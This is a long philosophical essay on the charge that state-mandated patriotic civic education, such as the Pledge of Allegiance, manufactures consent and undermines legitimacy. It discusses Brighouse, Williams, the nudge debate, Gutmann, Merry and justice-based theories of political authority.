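# Replies to the charge that patriotic civic education manufactures consent

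## The charge that schools manufacture consent

Patriotic civic education is teaching that a state requires in its schools to build pupils' attachment to the country and its institutions, as well as their knowledge of them. It is one part of civic education, which, in the broad sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civic Education*, covers every process that affects people's beliefs, commitments and actions as members of a community. Families, religions and mass media also take part, often without meaning to. Schools attract most of the attention because their teaching is deliberate and because civic habits are easier to change while people are young.

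Those same two facts make philosophers uneasy about legitimacy, the moral standing of a state to make and enforce law. Many liberals hold that a state is legitimate only if its citizens freely accept it, although whether legitimacy needs consent at all is in dispute. If the state's own schools taught citizens to accept it, their acceptance as adults seems to prove little. In *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy*, Harry Brighouse (1998) developed this thought into an argument against most of the civic education that his fellow liberals defend. The manufactured-consent objection is that consent the state has produced through schooling cannot show that the state is legitimate.

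After the attacks of September 2001, many American states and districts required public schools to begin the day with the Pledge of Allegiance, a promise of loyalty to the flag and the republic. By law any pupil may decline. In his later book *On Education*, Brighouse compares the announcements made in two schools. In one, the speaker tells pupils that they may refrain and then orders them to stand and recite. In the other, the speaker explains that America values liberty and that refraining is a constitutional right, and invites those who wish to recite to stand. The second school treats its pupils better, but Brighouse thinks neither should organise the recitation, because even the children who join in gladly are acquiring a loyalty for which nobody has given them a reason, and acquiring it from an arm of the state to which they are becoming loyal.

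### Brighouse's conditions on consent

Brighouse distinguishes legitimacy from justice, meaning the fairness of a state's institutions and of what they do. An observer can judge whether courts and taxes are fair without asking whether anyone accepts them. On his account, a state might therefore have legitimacy or justice without the other. The two can also conflict, since the only policies that would advance one may violate the other.

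He relies on three conditions of legitimacy that he takes most liberal accounts to share, rather than offering a new theory. Nobody can expect unanimous consent, if only because some people are, in his phrase, "congenitally bloody-minded", so the first condition is that citizens would consent if they were reasonable, informed and not overly self-interested. A state could meet this condition even if all its actual citizens rejected the state. Liberals therefore usually add a second condition, that the state should aim for the actual consent of at least a majority, and preferably a vast one. Because governments can obtain large majorities by ugly means, the third condition is that this actual consent must be free and authentic.

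Most of the objection depends on how Brighouse explains "free and authentic" consent. He writes that consent is not free and authentic if the state simply caused it through "mechanisms which have nothing to do with the appropriateness of the arrangements". His examples are the persecution of dissenters, a programme of indoctrination, and a "loyalty drug" in the water supply. Liberal principles of justice already forbid persecution, but Brighouse thinks they do not straightforwardly forbid the other two, so he needs a separate condition on consent.

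Brighouse objects to consent whose cause does not depend on how good the institutions are, not to all consent that the state causes. A government that runs honest courts and pays pensions on time also causes its citizens to approve of it, and nobody would call that approval manufactured. One can derive from this a notion he does not name, merit-sensitive influence, which wins support only so far as the institutions deserve it and would fail if they did not.

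We can apply this notion by holding the influence fixed and supposing that the institutions get worse. If the courts became corrupt, approval based on experience of them would fall. An accurate lesson on how the courts treat poor defendants would also stop winning support, because it would now contain bad news. The morning recitation of the Pledge would not change. The Pledge has also served different political purposes. Francis Bellamy, a Christian socialist, wrote it in 1892 to build the national unity that he thought a planned economy would need, and Congress added "under God" in 1954 to set America apart from communism. The same ritual could serve both purposes because it builds attachment without examining what people become attached to.

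The test is less clear-cut than it sounds. Most lessons mix honest information with flattery, so merit-sensitivity comes in degrees. Children in a bad enough country may also notice that the words of a ritual do not match what they see around them. Peter Levine, who writes on civic education and defends patriotic teaching, observes that ham-fisted efforts to make children patriotic can backfire. Whether a given practice would still produce loyalty under worse institutions is thus partly an empirical question, though the philosophers mostly settle it by intuition. The test also needs a view of merit that does not itself come from consent, so it has to borrow from justice after all. The two ideas are still distinct, because a loyalty drug would work just as well on the citizens of a perfectly just state, and so the justice of a state does not guarantee that its support is of the right kind.

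### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place the argument is short.

1. A state is legitimate only if its citizens freely consent to it.
2. Consent is not free, in the relevant sense, if the state caused it by means that would have worked whatever the merit of its institutions.
3. Patriotic civic education works by such means, and the schools that give it act for the state.
4. A good part of the consent that citizens later give comes from this schooling.

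Consent that schools manufacture therefore cannot show that the state is legitimate, though it does not follow that the state is illegitimate. Brighouse's 1998 article relies mostly on the modest conclusion that when a state has taught belief in its own legitimacy, it is hard to be confident that its citizens consent freely, or would have done so. In *On Education* he goes further, saying that the teaching taints whatever consent the state later receives, much as a daughter's adoration is tainted if her father obtained it by systematic deceit. The modest version is easier to defend, since the stronger one also requires the claim that consent loses its moral force because of where it came from, even when citizens would have given it anyway.

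Children matter to the third step not only because they are easy to influence, but also because they may learn the standards for judging government propaganda from the same teacher who delivers it. An adult can at least apply standards formed elsewhere. The political theorist William Galston, who favours teaching a heroic version of national history for the sake of stability, argues that citizens should cede as much of their private conscience as is needed to preserve the conditions in which people can exercise conscience at all. Brighouse asks how anyone could trust a judgment about how much to cede when the body receiving the concession has deliberately shaped that judgment.

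Schooling can instil both dispositions and verdicts, and the debate often fails to distinguish them. A disposition is a settled tendency to feel, notice or act, such as tolerance or respect for law. A verdict is a judgment on a particular question, such as whether this government or institution deserves support. The Pledge aims to instil a disposition, loyalty, but a child who promises loyalty to a republic "with liberty and justice for all" is also rehearsing a verdict on it. Brighouse objects to schools instilling either. He finds the teaching of misleading history especially troubling. He also thinks it is a problem for the state to teach any virtues, even when the programme includes some training in critical thought, so the charge covers much more than flags and anthems.

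The charge does not apply to every belief a person picked up in childhood. Brighouse gives the example of someone who became a socialist through a beloved grandmother's stories. If that person later tests their socialism against serious rivals and it survives, they now hold it autonomously, whatever its origin. A school could likewise repair much of the damage by directing pupils' criticism at the values it teaches, which is Brighouse's condition for permissible civic education. He also suggests treating legitimacy as a matter of degree. On this view, the fewer the barriers to free and unmanipulated consent, the more that consent legitimates the state, and the state need not show that every busy citizen has thought the constitution through.

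The fourth step is a causal claim, and the evidence for it is uneven. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers from the 1960s to the 1980s largely assumed that civics programmes had no lasting effect, whereas many later studies found substantial effects. But the practices the encyclopedia mentions are discussion of controversial issues, hands-on action and reflection, which are close to what Brighouse wants schools to do. The effects of these practices on pupils give some reason to think that schools can shape citizens, but they are poor evidence about daily recitation.

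### Williams's Critical Theory Principle

Bernard Williams reached a similar thought from a different starting point in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), a posthumous essay collection. He held that the first question of politics is how to secure order, protection and trust, and that a state that answers it by terrorising people has become part of the problem. Anyone who claims authority over others, rather than merely overpowering them, owes them a justification, a requirement he calls the Basic Legitimation Demand. He lists "children being educated in this structure" among the people to whom someone must be able to explain the difference between authority and domination.

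People might accept a justification of power only because those in power have drilled them to accept it. Williams therefore adopts what he calls the critical theory principle, that acceptance of a justification does not count if it was produced by the coercive power supposedly being justified. He thinks the principle is sound but hard to apply, because so much depends on what "produced by" means.

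Glen Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, takes Williams's test to be whether the ruled would still accept their rulers' legitimacy if they were not subject to force. The test of merit-sensitivity is whether support would survive if the merit were removed. The two tests usually agree, but they can give different results. Suppose that a law compels children to attend accurate and critical lessons about their parliament, and that some come to support parliament because of what they learn. Without the compulsion they might never have learned it, so on a broad reading of "produced by" their acceptance is suspect, although the influence on them was fully merit-sensitive. Or suppose that people love their country because of songs they sang at voluntary festivals. Force did not produce that love, but it would have grown just as well under a worse government. If the state organised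 the festivals, Brighouse has a complaint where Williams may have none. The two Pledge announcements also matter more to Williams than to Brighouse, since they differ chiefly in how much pressure they put on the child.

Williams is concerned with domination wherever it occurs. His principle applies most easily when people disadvantaged by race or gender accept a story that justifies their disadvantage. He is slower to condemn a society whose members all share the same unsound beliefs, provided that those beliefs do not serve to keep a stronger group in power. Brighouse's condition makes no such exception. For him, a contented majority that reveres its constitution because its schools taught reverence raises the same doubt about consent as an oppressed minority would.

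Brighouse and Williams also disagree about how much legitimacy depends on consent. Brighouse requires that most citizens actually and freely give it, so tainted acceptance leaves one of his conditions of legitimacy unmet. Williams requires a justification that makes sense to people as a justification, given their history, and he allows that non-liberal states have met this standard and that a few may still do so. For him, tainted acceptance removes one piece of support for a state's claim to authority.

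Williams also hoped to draw his standard from politics itself rather than from a prior morality, and commentators dispute whether he succeeded. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, defends him against critics who find moral assumptions hidden in his account of legitimacy. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the Critical Theory Principle is an epistemic criterion, a standard for how people come to hold beliefs, and that it fits poorly with Williams's realism. If Aytac is right, Williams's view is closer to Brighouse's, because asking whether a belief about authority was well formed is close to asking whether it responds to merit.

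### What a reply can do

A defender of patriotic civic education can deny a premise, as Levine does with the claim about causes. He says that schools have no monopoly on pupils' attention, since they compete with religious leaders, advertisers and politicians who denounce the national government, so the danger of brainwashing is slight. A defender can also accept the charge and argue that something else outweighs it. Brighouse allows for this reply, since he admits that he does not know whether justice or legitimacy should give way when they conflict. In *Is Teaching Patriotism Justified?*, a blog post signed only with his first name (Harry 2006), he rests his case on weighing likely benefits against likely costs, and his own judgment is "don't do it". Or the defender can leave the argument unchallenged and change the teaching so that the third step is no longer true of it.

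The replies differ in what teaching they can protect. Successfully denying the charge might save the Pledge as it stands. Admitting a loss but arguing that a greater good outweighs it protects only as much teaching as that good requires. Changing the teaching protects the new lessons but gives up the old ones.

Defenders of patriotic civic education make four main replies to the charge. The first is that every regime shapes its citizens' attitudes whether or not it teaches civics, so no consent is free of the state's influence. The second is that legitimacy depends on whether institutions are just, not on how citizens came to accept them. The third is that schools may form dispositions, such as tolerance and respect for law, as long as they do not tell students what to conclude. The fourth is that free judgment needs a stable order, so teaching that keeps the order stable protects the freedom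 it seems to threaten.

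## A state that teaches no civics, and whether influence can be avoided

A government could respond to the charge by giving up civic education, so that no lesson in its schools aimed at attachment to the country. Brighouse considers such a state in his 1998 article and concludes that it would still have a problem with consent.

A state that teaches no civics still sets national holidays, which keep certain traditions alive, and publishes official reports and histories. It holds a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, and when it uses force justly, people will probably think better of it. It also writes the rules for firms, churches and clubs, and so affects the atmosphere in which people come to accept it. By publicly guaranteeing basic rights, it encourages citizens to see themselves as having rights, which Brighouse counts as a way of conditioning their support. He regards such "weak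 conditioning" as a predictable result of many things a liberal state properly does. Giving up civics might reduce this conditioning, but it would not remove it.

Defenders of patriotic civic education can use this concession against him. If even a state that teaches no civics conditions consent, then the Pledge does openly what every state does anyway. The inevitability reply has these steps:

1. Every state shapes its citizens' attitudes towards it, whatever its schools teach.
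2. What a state cannot avoid doing cannot be wrong.
3. Civic education is one way of shaping attitudes, so it is not wrong.

### Testing the steps

The first step is true, but some of the influences it covers pass the test of merit-sensitivity. Support that comes from fair policing would fall if the police became brutal. Support that comes from an independence-day holiday probably would not fall if the government became bad, since people would still enjoy the day off. Support that comes from official history could pass or fail, depending on how honest the history is. A guarantee of rights might win some support even if the courts ignored it, but people who have learned to think of themselves as having rights would also have grounds to condemn the courts. Much of what Brighouse lists as conditioning is therefore harmless by his own account of free consent, and he may have conceded more than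 he needed to.

The second step relies on the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. That seems right, so we should not blame a state for having some effect on opinion, but we may still blame it for the size of the effect. Any government that allows cars will see some road deaths, but it still has a duty to set speed limits.

It is also doubtful that a principle about wrongdoing answers the charge, because the manufactured-consent objection concerns whether consent is good evidence of a state's legitimacy. If people could read a thermometer only by holding it in a warm hand, they would do nothing wrong, but the reading would still be too high. Likewise, consent that a state cannot help influencing may be poor evidence of its legitimacy, even though nobody is at fault.

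The third step does not follow, and a state that teaches no civics is the counterexample. Such a state still influences its citizens, so it can be used to argue that influence is unavoidable, but it also shows that civic education can be avoided.

A holiday on the anniversary of independence affects attitudes even if parliament created it only to give workers a rest. If officials add a parade because they hope it will change attitudes, the influence is intended. They may then bring the parade into schools, where the law compels children to attend, and design it to make them love the republic rather than, say, know when it was founded. No government can avoid the effect its holidays have on the people who live there, including children. But it can choose not to intend the effect, seek out children for it, or aim it at loyalty to itself. The charge against the Pledge is about these avoidable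 choices.

A state that teaches no civics would presumably still teach some history, where influence is harder to avoid. Levine points out that no selection of historical topics is neutral or random. He concludes that schools may choose topics to promote patriotism, provided that the patriotism is realistic and has ethical limits. The premise seems correct, but the conclusion needs more support. A teacher could instead choose events by how much they explain about the present, which would sometimes favour the country and sometimes embarrass it.

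A more promising argument starts from the same facts. If consent counts only when the state played no part in producing it, then no state has ever had consent that counts, and a condition that no state can meet is probably mistaken. This would be a serious objection to a theorist who required consent free of all state influence, but Brighouse requires only that the cause of consent have something to do with the merit of the arrangements. He is also willing to treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so he can say that a state with some weak conditioning is fairly legitimate and a state with a loyalty drug is hardly legitimate at all.

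Brighouse also argues that since a state will affect children's later consent whatever it does, even if it teaches no civics, it owes them the means of examining that effect. He proposes what he calls autonomy-facilitating education, in which pupils would study the ordinary academic subjects, learn to tell fallacious arguments from sound ones, and get to know a range of religious, non-religious and anti-religious ethical views in some detail. They would also learn how people have dealt with moral conflict, including how some converted or lost their faith. Schools would teach these skills much as they teach Latin, without trying to ensure that pupils go on using them. Brighouse thinks it is empty to call a state legitimate on the grounds that autonomous citizens would have accepted it, if that state has not made sure that its citizens could become autonomous. If he is right, unavoidable influence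 gives schools a reason to train pupils' judgment, but not to teach the Pledge.

### The dispute over nudges

Lawyers, economists and philosophers have argued about a very similar inference. Sunstein (2024) defines a nudge as an intervention that steers people in a particular direction while letting them go their own way, and that does not rely on significant material incentives. Reminders and default rules are nudges, but taxes and fines are not.

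The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler gave the argument its best-known form. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003), they imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She has to put something first. She could choose the order she thinks will leave customers best off, pick an order at random, choose the one most likely to make them obese, or try to give them what they would have chosen on their own. Opponents of paternalism will favour the last option. Sunstein and Thaler reply that if the order affects what people choose, customers may have no settled preference for her to follow. In such situations, they say, there is "no alternative to a kind of paternalism", and governments too have to provide some starting point.

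The parallel with schooling is closest in the case of preferences. A state cannot leave children's political opinions as they would have been without it, because a six-year-old has hardly any, and there is no fact about what she would think of the republic if she had grown up under no state at all. *Shaping People's Preferences*, a liberal defence of tobacco control, extends the argument from single choices to preferences. It starts from the claim that people's social environment inevitably influences their preferences and that somebody must design it one way or another, and concludes that shaping preferences can be permissible and even morally required.

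The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Bryan Welch answered Sunstein and Thaler in a 2010 essay, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. They accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible where nobody can avoid it, but they hold that shaping choices on purpose is still different from shaping them unintentionally. They argue that even if people would have chosen just as badly when left alone, deliberately steering them still imposes one person's will on another.

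Hausman and Welch distinguish freedom, the range of alternatives a person has, from autonomy, the person's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge can leave freedom untouched and still reduce autonomy. They imagine a government that increases toothbrushing by flashing a message on television too briefly for viewers to notice. Such a message may threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than a law that punishes drivers for not wearing seat belts, because a driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has still made up his own mind.

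This complicates the comparison between the two schools' Pledge announcements. The school that orders pupils to stand is more coercive, but a pupil who resents the order keeps her own opinion of the republic. A school that makes the recitation warm and voluntary may do more to change that opinion. Hausman and Welch are friendlier to measures that improve decisions without favouring any option, such as cooling-off periods or a requirement to make an active choice. A school could do something similar by presenting reasons on both sides and then asking each pupil to decide whether to recite, with no expectation that they will stand.

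Hausman and Welch also admit that rational persuasion may never be pure, since a speaker's smile or air of authority may help to persuade. A defender of the Pledge could use this to argue that every teacher influences pupils by charm. Hausman and Welch reply that offering facts and valid arguments still differs greatly in aim from exploiting people's inattention. I think this answers the claim that all teaching is equally manipulative, though it gives no way to measure how much charm is too much.

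Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, think the distinction between intended and unintended influence loses its force in some cases. They agree that a cafeteria director can avoid paternalism, since she need not aim at anyone's welfare, and that she can avoid nudging. They regard it as trivially true that some influence from the surroundings is unavoidable. They then suppose that a manager called Carolyn can reliably predict what her customers will eat under every available arrangement, including the existing one. Whatever she does, she knowingly brings about some pattern of eating, so a customer cannot fairly complain that she steered him. He could fairly complain about Naïve Bill, a beginner who knows the effect of only one arrangement and decides to try it, because Bill could have left things alone.

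An education ministry might resemble either Bill or Carolyn. Carolyn needs only a fairly good idea of how customers as a group will respond, but a ministry like her would still have to know roughly what its pupils would come to think of the state with civics lessons and without them. Researchers' views on whether civics has lasting effects have changed a good deal since the 1960s, which suggests that most ministries are closer to Bill. Better evidence, of the sort that a Chinese textbook reform has since made possible, would make them more like Carolyn and weaken the complaint about intention.

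Knowledge of this kind also helps the critics of civics. In a continuation of the story, Carolyn loses her job, the remaining staff reproduce her arrangement by accident, and James, an equally expert manager, arrives and happily leaves it in place. Ivanković and Moles hold that the customer has the same grounds for complaint against James as against Carolyn. So a minister who inherits the Pledge and knows how it affects pupils cannot excuse himself by saying that he merely left it alone.

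Arguments that influence is unavoidable also answer only the objection that someone arranged it. People may still object to what it steers them towards. Patriotic civic education steers people towards loyalty to the body that does the steering, which makes the cafeteria a poor model. Carolyn, the cafeteria manager, gains nothing when her customers eat salad. Suppose instead that the customers vote each year on whether to keep her, and that she has found an arrangement that makes them fond of her however bad the food is. She could not defend it by saying that every arrangement has some effect on the vote, because she could choose the arrangement on other grounds or leave the decision to someone with no stake in the result.

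In the abstract of a later essay, reprinted by The Living Library, Sunstein calls it pointless to object to choice architecture as such but reasonable to object to particular nudges. The Pledge is a particular practice, so the inevitability of influence does not by itself excuse it. A critic in Cato Unbound complains that the talk of inevitability is itself a framing device. Sunstein and Thaler urge their readers to ask which form of paternalism to choose instead of whether to be paternalistic, and people tend to accept a question as it is put to them. Similarly, a ministry that asks only how to teach loyalty has stopped considering whether to teach less of it.

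### Conscious social reproduction

Some critics of nudging worry less about influence than about who controls it. In *Power to Nudge*, Schmidt describes their objection that nudges are hard for individuals and democratic bodies to control because they are so inconspicuous. This, they argue, increases a government's uncontrolled power over its citizens. One remedy would be to make the influence public and let citizens decide about it.

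The political theorist Amy Gutmann built her account of civic education around an ideal she calls conscious social reproduction. Adults in any society pass on habits and beliefs to children, and a society does this consciously when its citizens decide together what to pass on. *Democracy & democratic education* (Gutmann, 1993) gives the ideal three principles. Nonrepression leaves room for dissent and unpopular views. Nondiscrimination gives every child an education adequate for taking part in democratic politics. Democratic deliberation requires citizens to settle disagreements by exchanging reasons as equals.

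This reply is stronger than the three-step argument because it compares two ways of shaping children, rather than inferring that shaping them is permissible because it is inevitable. In a state that teaches no civics, children pick up their political habits from holidays, advertising and whatever officials happen to do, and nobody has to answer for the result. Under Gutmann's ideal, there is a curriculum that citizens can read, criticise and vote to change. The ideal also has citizens, rather than a government seeking its subjects' approval, prepare the people with whom they will later share power.

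The adults who decide on the curriculum were taught under the previous one. If it taught them to revere the constitution, they may choose to teach their children the same reverence, even after an open and orderly debate. Nonrepression is supposed to break this circle by allowing dissenters to object in every generation, but it will do so only if some pupils leave school able and willing to dissent.

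Brighouse also objects that the ideal expects too much of citizens. Gutmann counts taking part in politics as part of children's own good, but Brighouse thinks a good citizen of a liberal democracy may ignore politics altogether, except perhaps when justice is under threat. If he is right, Gutmann needs another reason for preparing every child to take part.

Michael Merry (2018), in *Can schools teach citizenship?*, doubts both the principle and the practice. On the principle, he holds that Brighouse's charge applies to Gutmann's ideal too, and he is also dissatisfied with Brighouse's remedy. Merry argues that the critical attention meant to make inherited commitments authentic is so vague and undemanding a standard that nearly everyone would meet it. He also suspects that liberal theorists use "dissent" to mean respectful disagreement with a policy, never opposition to the economic and political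 order itself.

Merry doubts that schools could put the ideal into practice. Pupils would have to meet people unlike themselves on equal terms, but neighbourhoods and schools are heavily segregated and schools sort pupils into tracks. In many European countries, a single test score at about age 12 largely determines whether a child will keep sharing classes with children from very different backgrounds. Few teachers are inclined to start discussions of controversial issues, and schools tend to treat dissent as misbehaviour. Merry acknowledges exceptions, such as the American high school students who walked out in early 2018 to protest against gun violence, but he thinks political progress generally happens in spite of state-directed citizenship teaching.

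Gutmann's defenders can answer that she described the schools we need rather than the schools we have, and Merry accepts that theorists like her know the difference. But the evidence still weakens her argument as a reply to the charge. She compared abstention with schools that shape children openly and democratically. If real schools do not do that, governments are choosing between abstention and ordinary civics lessons, which her ideal does not defend.

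Merry's two doubts are in some tension. He reports that mostly poor and minority pupils disengage from what schools try to teach them about citizenship, so the lessons are unlikely to have produced any consent those pupils later give the state. Perhaps the conditioning works mainly on children whom the state already treats well. Levine similarly says that the theory that early attachment to a country leads people to scrutinise it as adults fits his own case, but he concedes that it may not work as well for children who face evident injustice.

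Merry would keep modest lessons on constitutional rights and the purposes of government, and otherwise concentrate on making schools more just. This partly answers the legitimacy problem, though he does not present it that way. Pupils who came to trust the state because their school treated them fairly would be responding to something the state had done well, and their trust would fade if the treatment got worse.

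### Competition from other influences

Levine questions how much schools can do, since they have no monopoly on pupils' attention. He calls the worry about tainted consent serious and says it requires constant vigilance. But religious leaders teach that true sovereignty belongs to God, advertisers promote consumption over politics, and even within schools many teachers and administrators take a negative view of the national government. In this setting, he thinks it helps to present patriotism, in its various forms, as an ideal that pupils and their teachers can argue with.

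This competition reply denies that a good part of adult consent comes from schooling. It does not answer the claim that patriotic lessons would work whatever the merit of the institutions. Relying on it is also awkward for Levine, because he wants the lessons to succeed. He believes that patriotism encourages people to vote, join national movements and serve in government, and lessons too weak to taint consent may also be too weak to do that. His best answer is that rival influences change the kind of effect lessons have as well as its size. A pupil who hears several views of her country has to compare them, and the attachment that survives comparison is less like the effect of a drug.

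Rival influences can offset the Pledge only if there are enough of them and they reach most children. A child in a small town with one church and a loyal local newspaper may hear very little that conflicts with the Pledge. William Galston makes the same assumption for a different purpose when he holds that parents in a liberal society can hardly prevent their children from finding out how other people live. Brighouse agrees, but adds that we can't learn how people came to leave a way of life from the number who do. The surrounding culture does not always attract people by giving them reasons. Advertising may weaken the effect of the Pledge, but being pulled between the two doesn't mean a pupil is judging either on its merits.

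The rival influences must also be independent of the state and its assumptions. Ten newspapers that repeat the ministry's view amount to one influence. An advertiser who draws a teenager towards shopping gives her no reason to doubt the constitution. Even politicians who denounce the government commonly do so in the name of the country. Levine's examples of people who used patriotic sentiment to argue for their politics include Frederick Douglass, Woody Guthrie, Ronald Reagan and J. Edgar Hoover. The list shows how flexible patriotism is, as he intends, but it also suggests that fierce political rivals can leave attachment to the country itself unexamined.

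Schools also have advantages that ordinary competitors lack. Sunstein and Thaler observe that market pressure constrains a cafeteria only if customers can go elsewhere, and they mention that school cafeterias have some monopoly power. Classrooms have it too, since the law requires most children to attend some school and many families can afford only the public one.

Countries differ in how numerous and independent the rivals are, and researchers have begun to measure this. V-Dem's *Varieties of Indoctrination* (V-Indoc) dataset covers patriotism in education and the media, the centralisation of school systems, the politicisation of the curriculum, control over teachers, and state influence over the media. *Varieties of Indoctrination (V-Indoc) Dataset Available for Download* (Anja Neundorf, 2023) describes 27 indicators and 13 indices, based on the judgments of 760 country experts and covering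 160 countries from 1945 to 2021. The researchers do not tie indoctrination to any ideology or type of regime, so the data include democracies as well as dictatorships.

Several of these measures cover conditions that Levine's reply depends on. His sceptical teachers can speak up only where the state does not control what teachers say. Politicians and preachers can reach pupils more easily where the state has little influence over the media. V-Indoc also separates a state's capacity to instil ideas in its citizens from the content it teaches. This distinction matters because two countries' textbooks could stress patriotism equally while their pupils differ greatly in how much else they hear.

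Russia shows how much this can change within one country. Vladimir Putin has insisted since the early 2000s that pupils learn patriotic values at school. A study of Russian schooling from 1945 to 2021, using V-Indoc, found that his early reforms had limited success. Around the annexation of Crimea in 2014, the state invested in patriotic education again and clamped down on free expression in the classroom. The aim had not changed, but a reply that relied on sceptical teachers would have been more plausible in 2005 than in 2015.

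These figures are expert judgments about what states do, not records of what pupils come to believe. They still show why "every regime does it" is a weak defence of any particular regime, because it is equally true of a state that sets a few holidays and of one that controls its teachers and press. The competition reply distinguishes between these states, but it does not defend the second, which has silenced the rivals the reply depends on.

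## A just state that drugs its citizens, and whether consent matters

Defenders of patriotic civic education who give the inevitability reply or the competition reply accept that a state needs the free consent of its citizens. A defender can instead deny this and give the justice reply, which is that fair institutions are enough, so if lessons in loyalty help to keep the courts honest, it is no objection that the lessons also make consent less free. Brighouse considers this reply in his 1998 article, where he mentions a loyalty drug in passing. The drug is a good test of the reply because it separates support for a state from everything the state has done to earn it.

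Suppose a government puts a drug in the public water supply. Anyone who drinks it becomes attached to the country's constitution, whatever that constitution is like. The drug has no taste, does no harm to health and does not affect people's reasoning on other subjects. People who drink it sincerely tell pollsters that they accept the state.

The first of three imagined countries has fair courts, equal liberties and a decent standard of living for everyone, but its government adds the drug to the water. The second jails its critics and takes farms from a minority, and its government adds the same dose of the same drug. The third is as fair as the first, but its water is clean and its schools teach an open civics class, roughly along the lines Brighouse suggests. Pupils study how their institutions work and how people designed and reformed them, including how hard it can be to establish the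 facts. They read defenders of rival political and economic systems, at least some of whom reject liberalism, so that pupils in a capitalist country meet socialist critics of inequality and pupils in a socialist country meet defenders of capitalism. They also learn how political thinkers and movements have dealt with disagreement.

Someone may object that no just state would drug its citizens, so the fair country with the drug could not exist. If the objection is only that the government put something in the water without asking each person, it also applies to fluoride, and few people think fluoridation makes a country unjust. The objection must therefore be about what the drug does to political judgment. But then the objector has made free judgment about the state a part of justice, and can no longer say that the source of citizens' support does not matter. That may well be the right view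 of justice, but it gives up the simple form of the justice reply.

### Theories that rest a state's claim on justice

In *Obligation and Consent—II*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1966) divided the problem of political obligation into four questions: when a person must obey, whom she must obey, whether legitimate authority really differs from coercion, and why anyone must obey even a legitimate authority. She then found in the consent theories of John Locke and the philosopher Joseph Tussman a doctrine that does not depend on anyone actually consenting. Under this doctrine, which she calls hypothetical consent, what matters is whether people ought to consent to their government. They owe obedience to a good and just government that does what a government should, but not to a tyrannical one.

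Locke counted even travelling freely on a country's roads as tacit consent to its laws, but he denied that people could give a ruler arbitrary power over themselves. On his theory, then, nearly everyone under a decent government has consented and nobody under a tyrant has, so once we know what the government is like, we learn nothing more by asking who consented.

Consent theories appeal to people partly because many find a voluntary obligation easier to understand than one that simply applies to them. But Pitkin sees no reason to suppose that keeping promises is more natural or basic than obeying authority, and so no reason to derive obedience from a promise. Someone who asks why he should obey a just government could just as well ask why he should keep his word.

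On her view, the citizens of the fair country must obey its laws with or without the drug, even if half of them detest the constitution. The citizens of the unjust country have no such duty, and the drug does not create one, but it makes them less likely to notice that they have none. Pitkin describes outrage, unlike mere anger, as tied to principle. The rebel feels that nobody should have to put up with this, not only that he would rather not. She knows that outrage can be mistaken, as when a three-year-old is furious at not being allowed to drink detergent. But a drug that removed outrage would leave the people of the unjust country with no inclination to ask whether they had a right to resist, even though they had one.

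*On Using the Concept of Hypothetical Consent* criticises Pitkin's use of the idea as unclear and proposes a more subjective version, in which citizens keep their right to consent or dissent and a sovereign who assumes their consent has to take account of what they actually want. Relying on citizens' actual wishes makes the theory more vulnerable to the drug case. If the sovereign counts the wishes people have after drinking the water, it counts wishes the drug produced. The sovereign could instead count the wishes they had before, but people who have drunk the water since infancy had no earlier political wishes.

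John Rawls held that people have a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that apply to them. He called it natural because, like the duty not to be cruel, it binds people who never agreed to it. The duty therefore holds in the fair country with the drug as well as in the one with clean water. Rawls later added a principle of legitimacy, quoted by Brighouse, that permits the use of political power only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens "may reasonably be expected to endorse". A poll of drugged citizens would not show that a constitution meets this standard, because the standard depends on what reasonable people could accept, not on what these citizens say.

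Brighouse notes that Rawls apparently thought a constitution could be legitimate without fully carrying out his theory of justice. Rawls therefore uses "legitimacy" partly to mean a lower standard that an imperfect state can meet, while Brighouse uses it to mean a further requirement that even a perfectly just state might fail. Some of the disagreement about whether a just state needs consent comes from this difference in usage.

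The philosopher Allen Buchanan also denies that legitimacy needs consent. For him, a government is legitimate if it is morally justified in wielding political power, which depends mainly on whether it protects basic human rights by means that respect those rights. Where democratic institutions are possible, he requires those as well. These conditions make the drug harder to excuse. The drug in this example attaches people only to the constitution, so they could still vote a government out, but they could not come to want a different constitution. A drug that attached them to the ruling party would also make elections a formality. Buchanan could reasonably say that making people unable to want a different constitution violates freedom of thought, and that the fair country therefore fails his test because of how it keeps its support.

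David Estlund's theory of normative consent also derives authority from justice, but it keeps the language of consent. It starts from the fact that refusing consent is sometimes wrong. If a stranger needs your car to get an injured person to hospital, you may have a duty to let him use it. Likewise, people may have a duty to consent to a just state, and on this theory someone who wrongly refuses is under the state's authority anyway. A critic may object that most people have never had the chance to refuse. *Normative consent and authority* answers that if a person would have been bound even after refusing, it is strange to think she is bound only if someone offered her the choice.

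Even if a just state has authority over people who never agreed to it, it doesn't follow that the state may drug them into agreeing. The drug takes away only a power to refuse that would not have freed them, but taking it away can still wrong them. Suppose the stranger, instead of asking for the car, slips the owner a drug that makes him hand over the keys with a smile. The owner had a duty to lend the car, and the injured person reaches the hospital just as quickly, but the stranger has still wronged the owner.

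### Why a good state might lack a right to rule

A. John Simmons, the best-known recent defender of the view that authority needs personal consent, thinks the justice theorists answer the wrong question. He argues that even if it is good for a state to exist, or a particular state is a good one, it does not follow that the state has a right to direct any given person. An excellent plumber has no right to mend a stranger's pipes without asking and then send a bill. Similarly, on Simmons's view, fair courts and good roads give residents a reason to be glad of their state, but do not by themselves give it the right to command them.

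In the opening of his earlier book, *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), Simmons wrote of the "distressing inadequacies" of consent and contract theories, on which much of liberal political thought rests. Hardly anyone except a naturalised immigrant has ever done anything that looks like agreeing to be governed. He concludes that most existing states lack the right they claim over most of their residents, although many of those residents may still have good moral reasons not to break the law.

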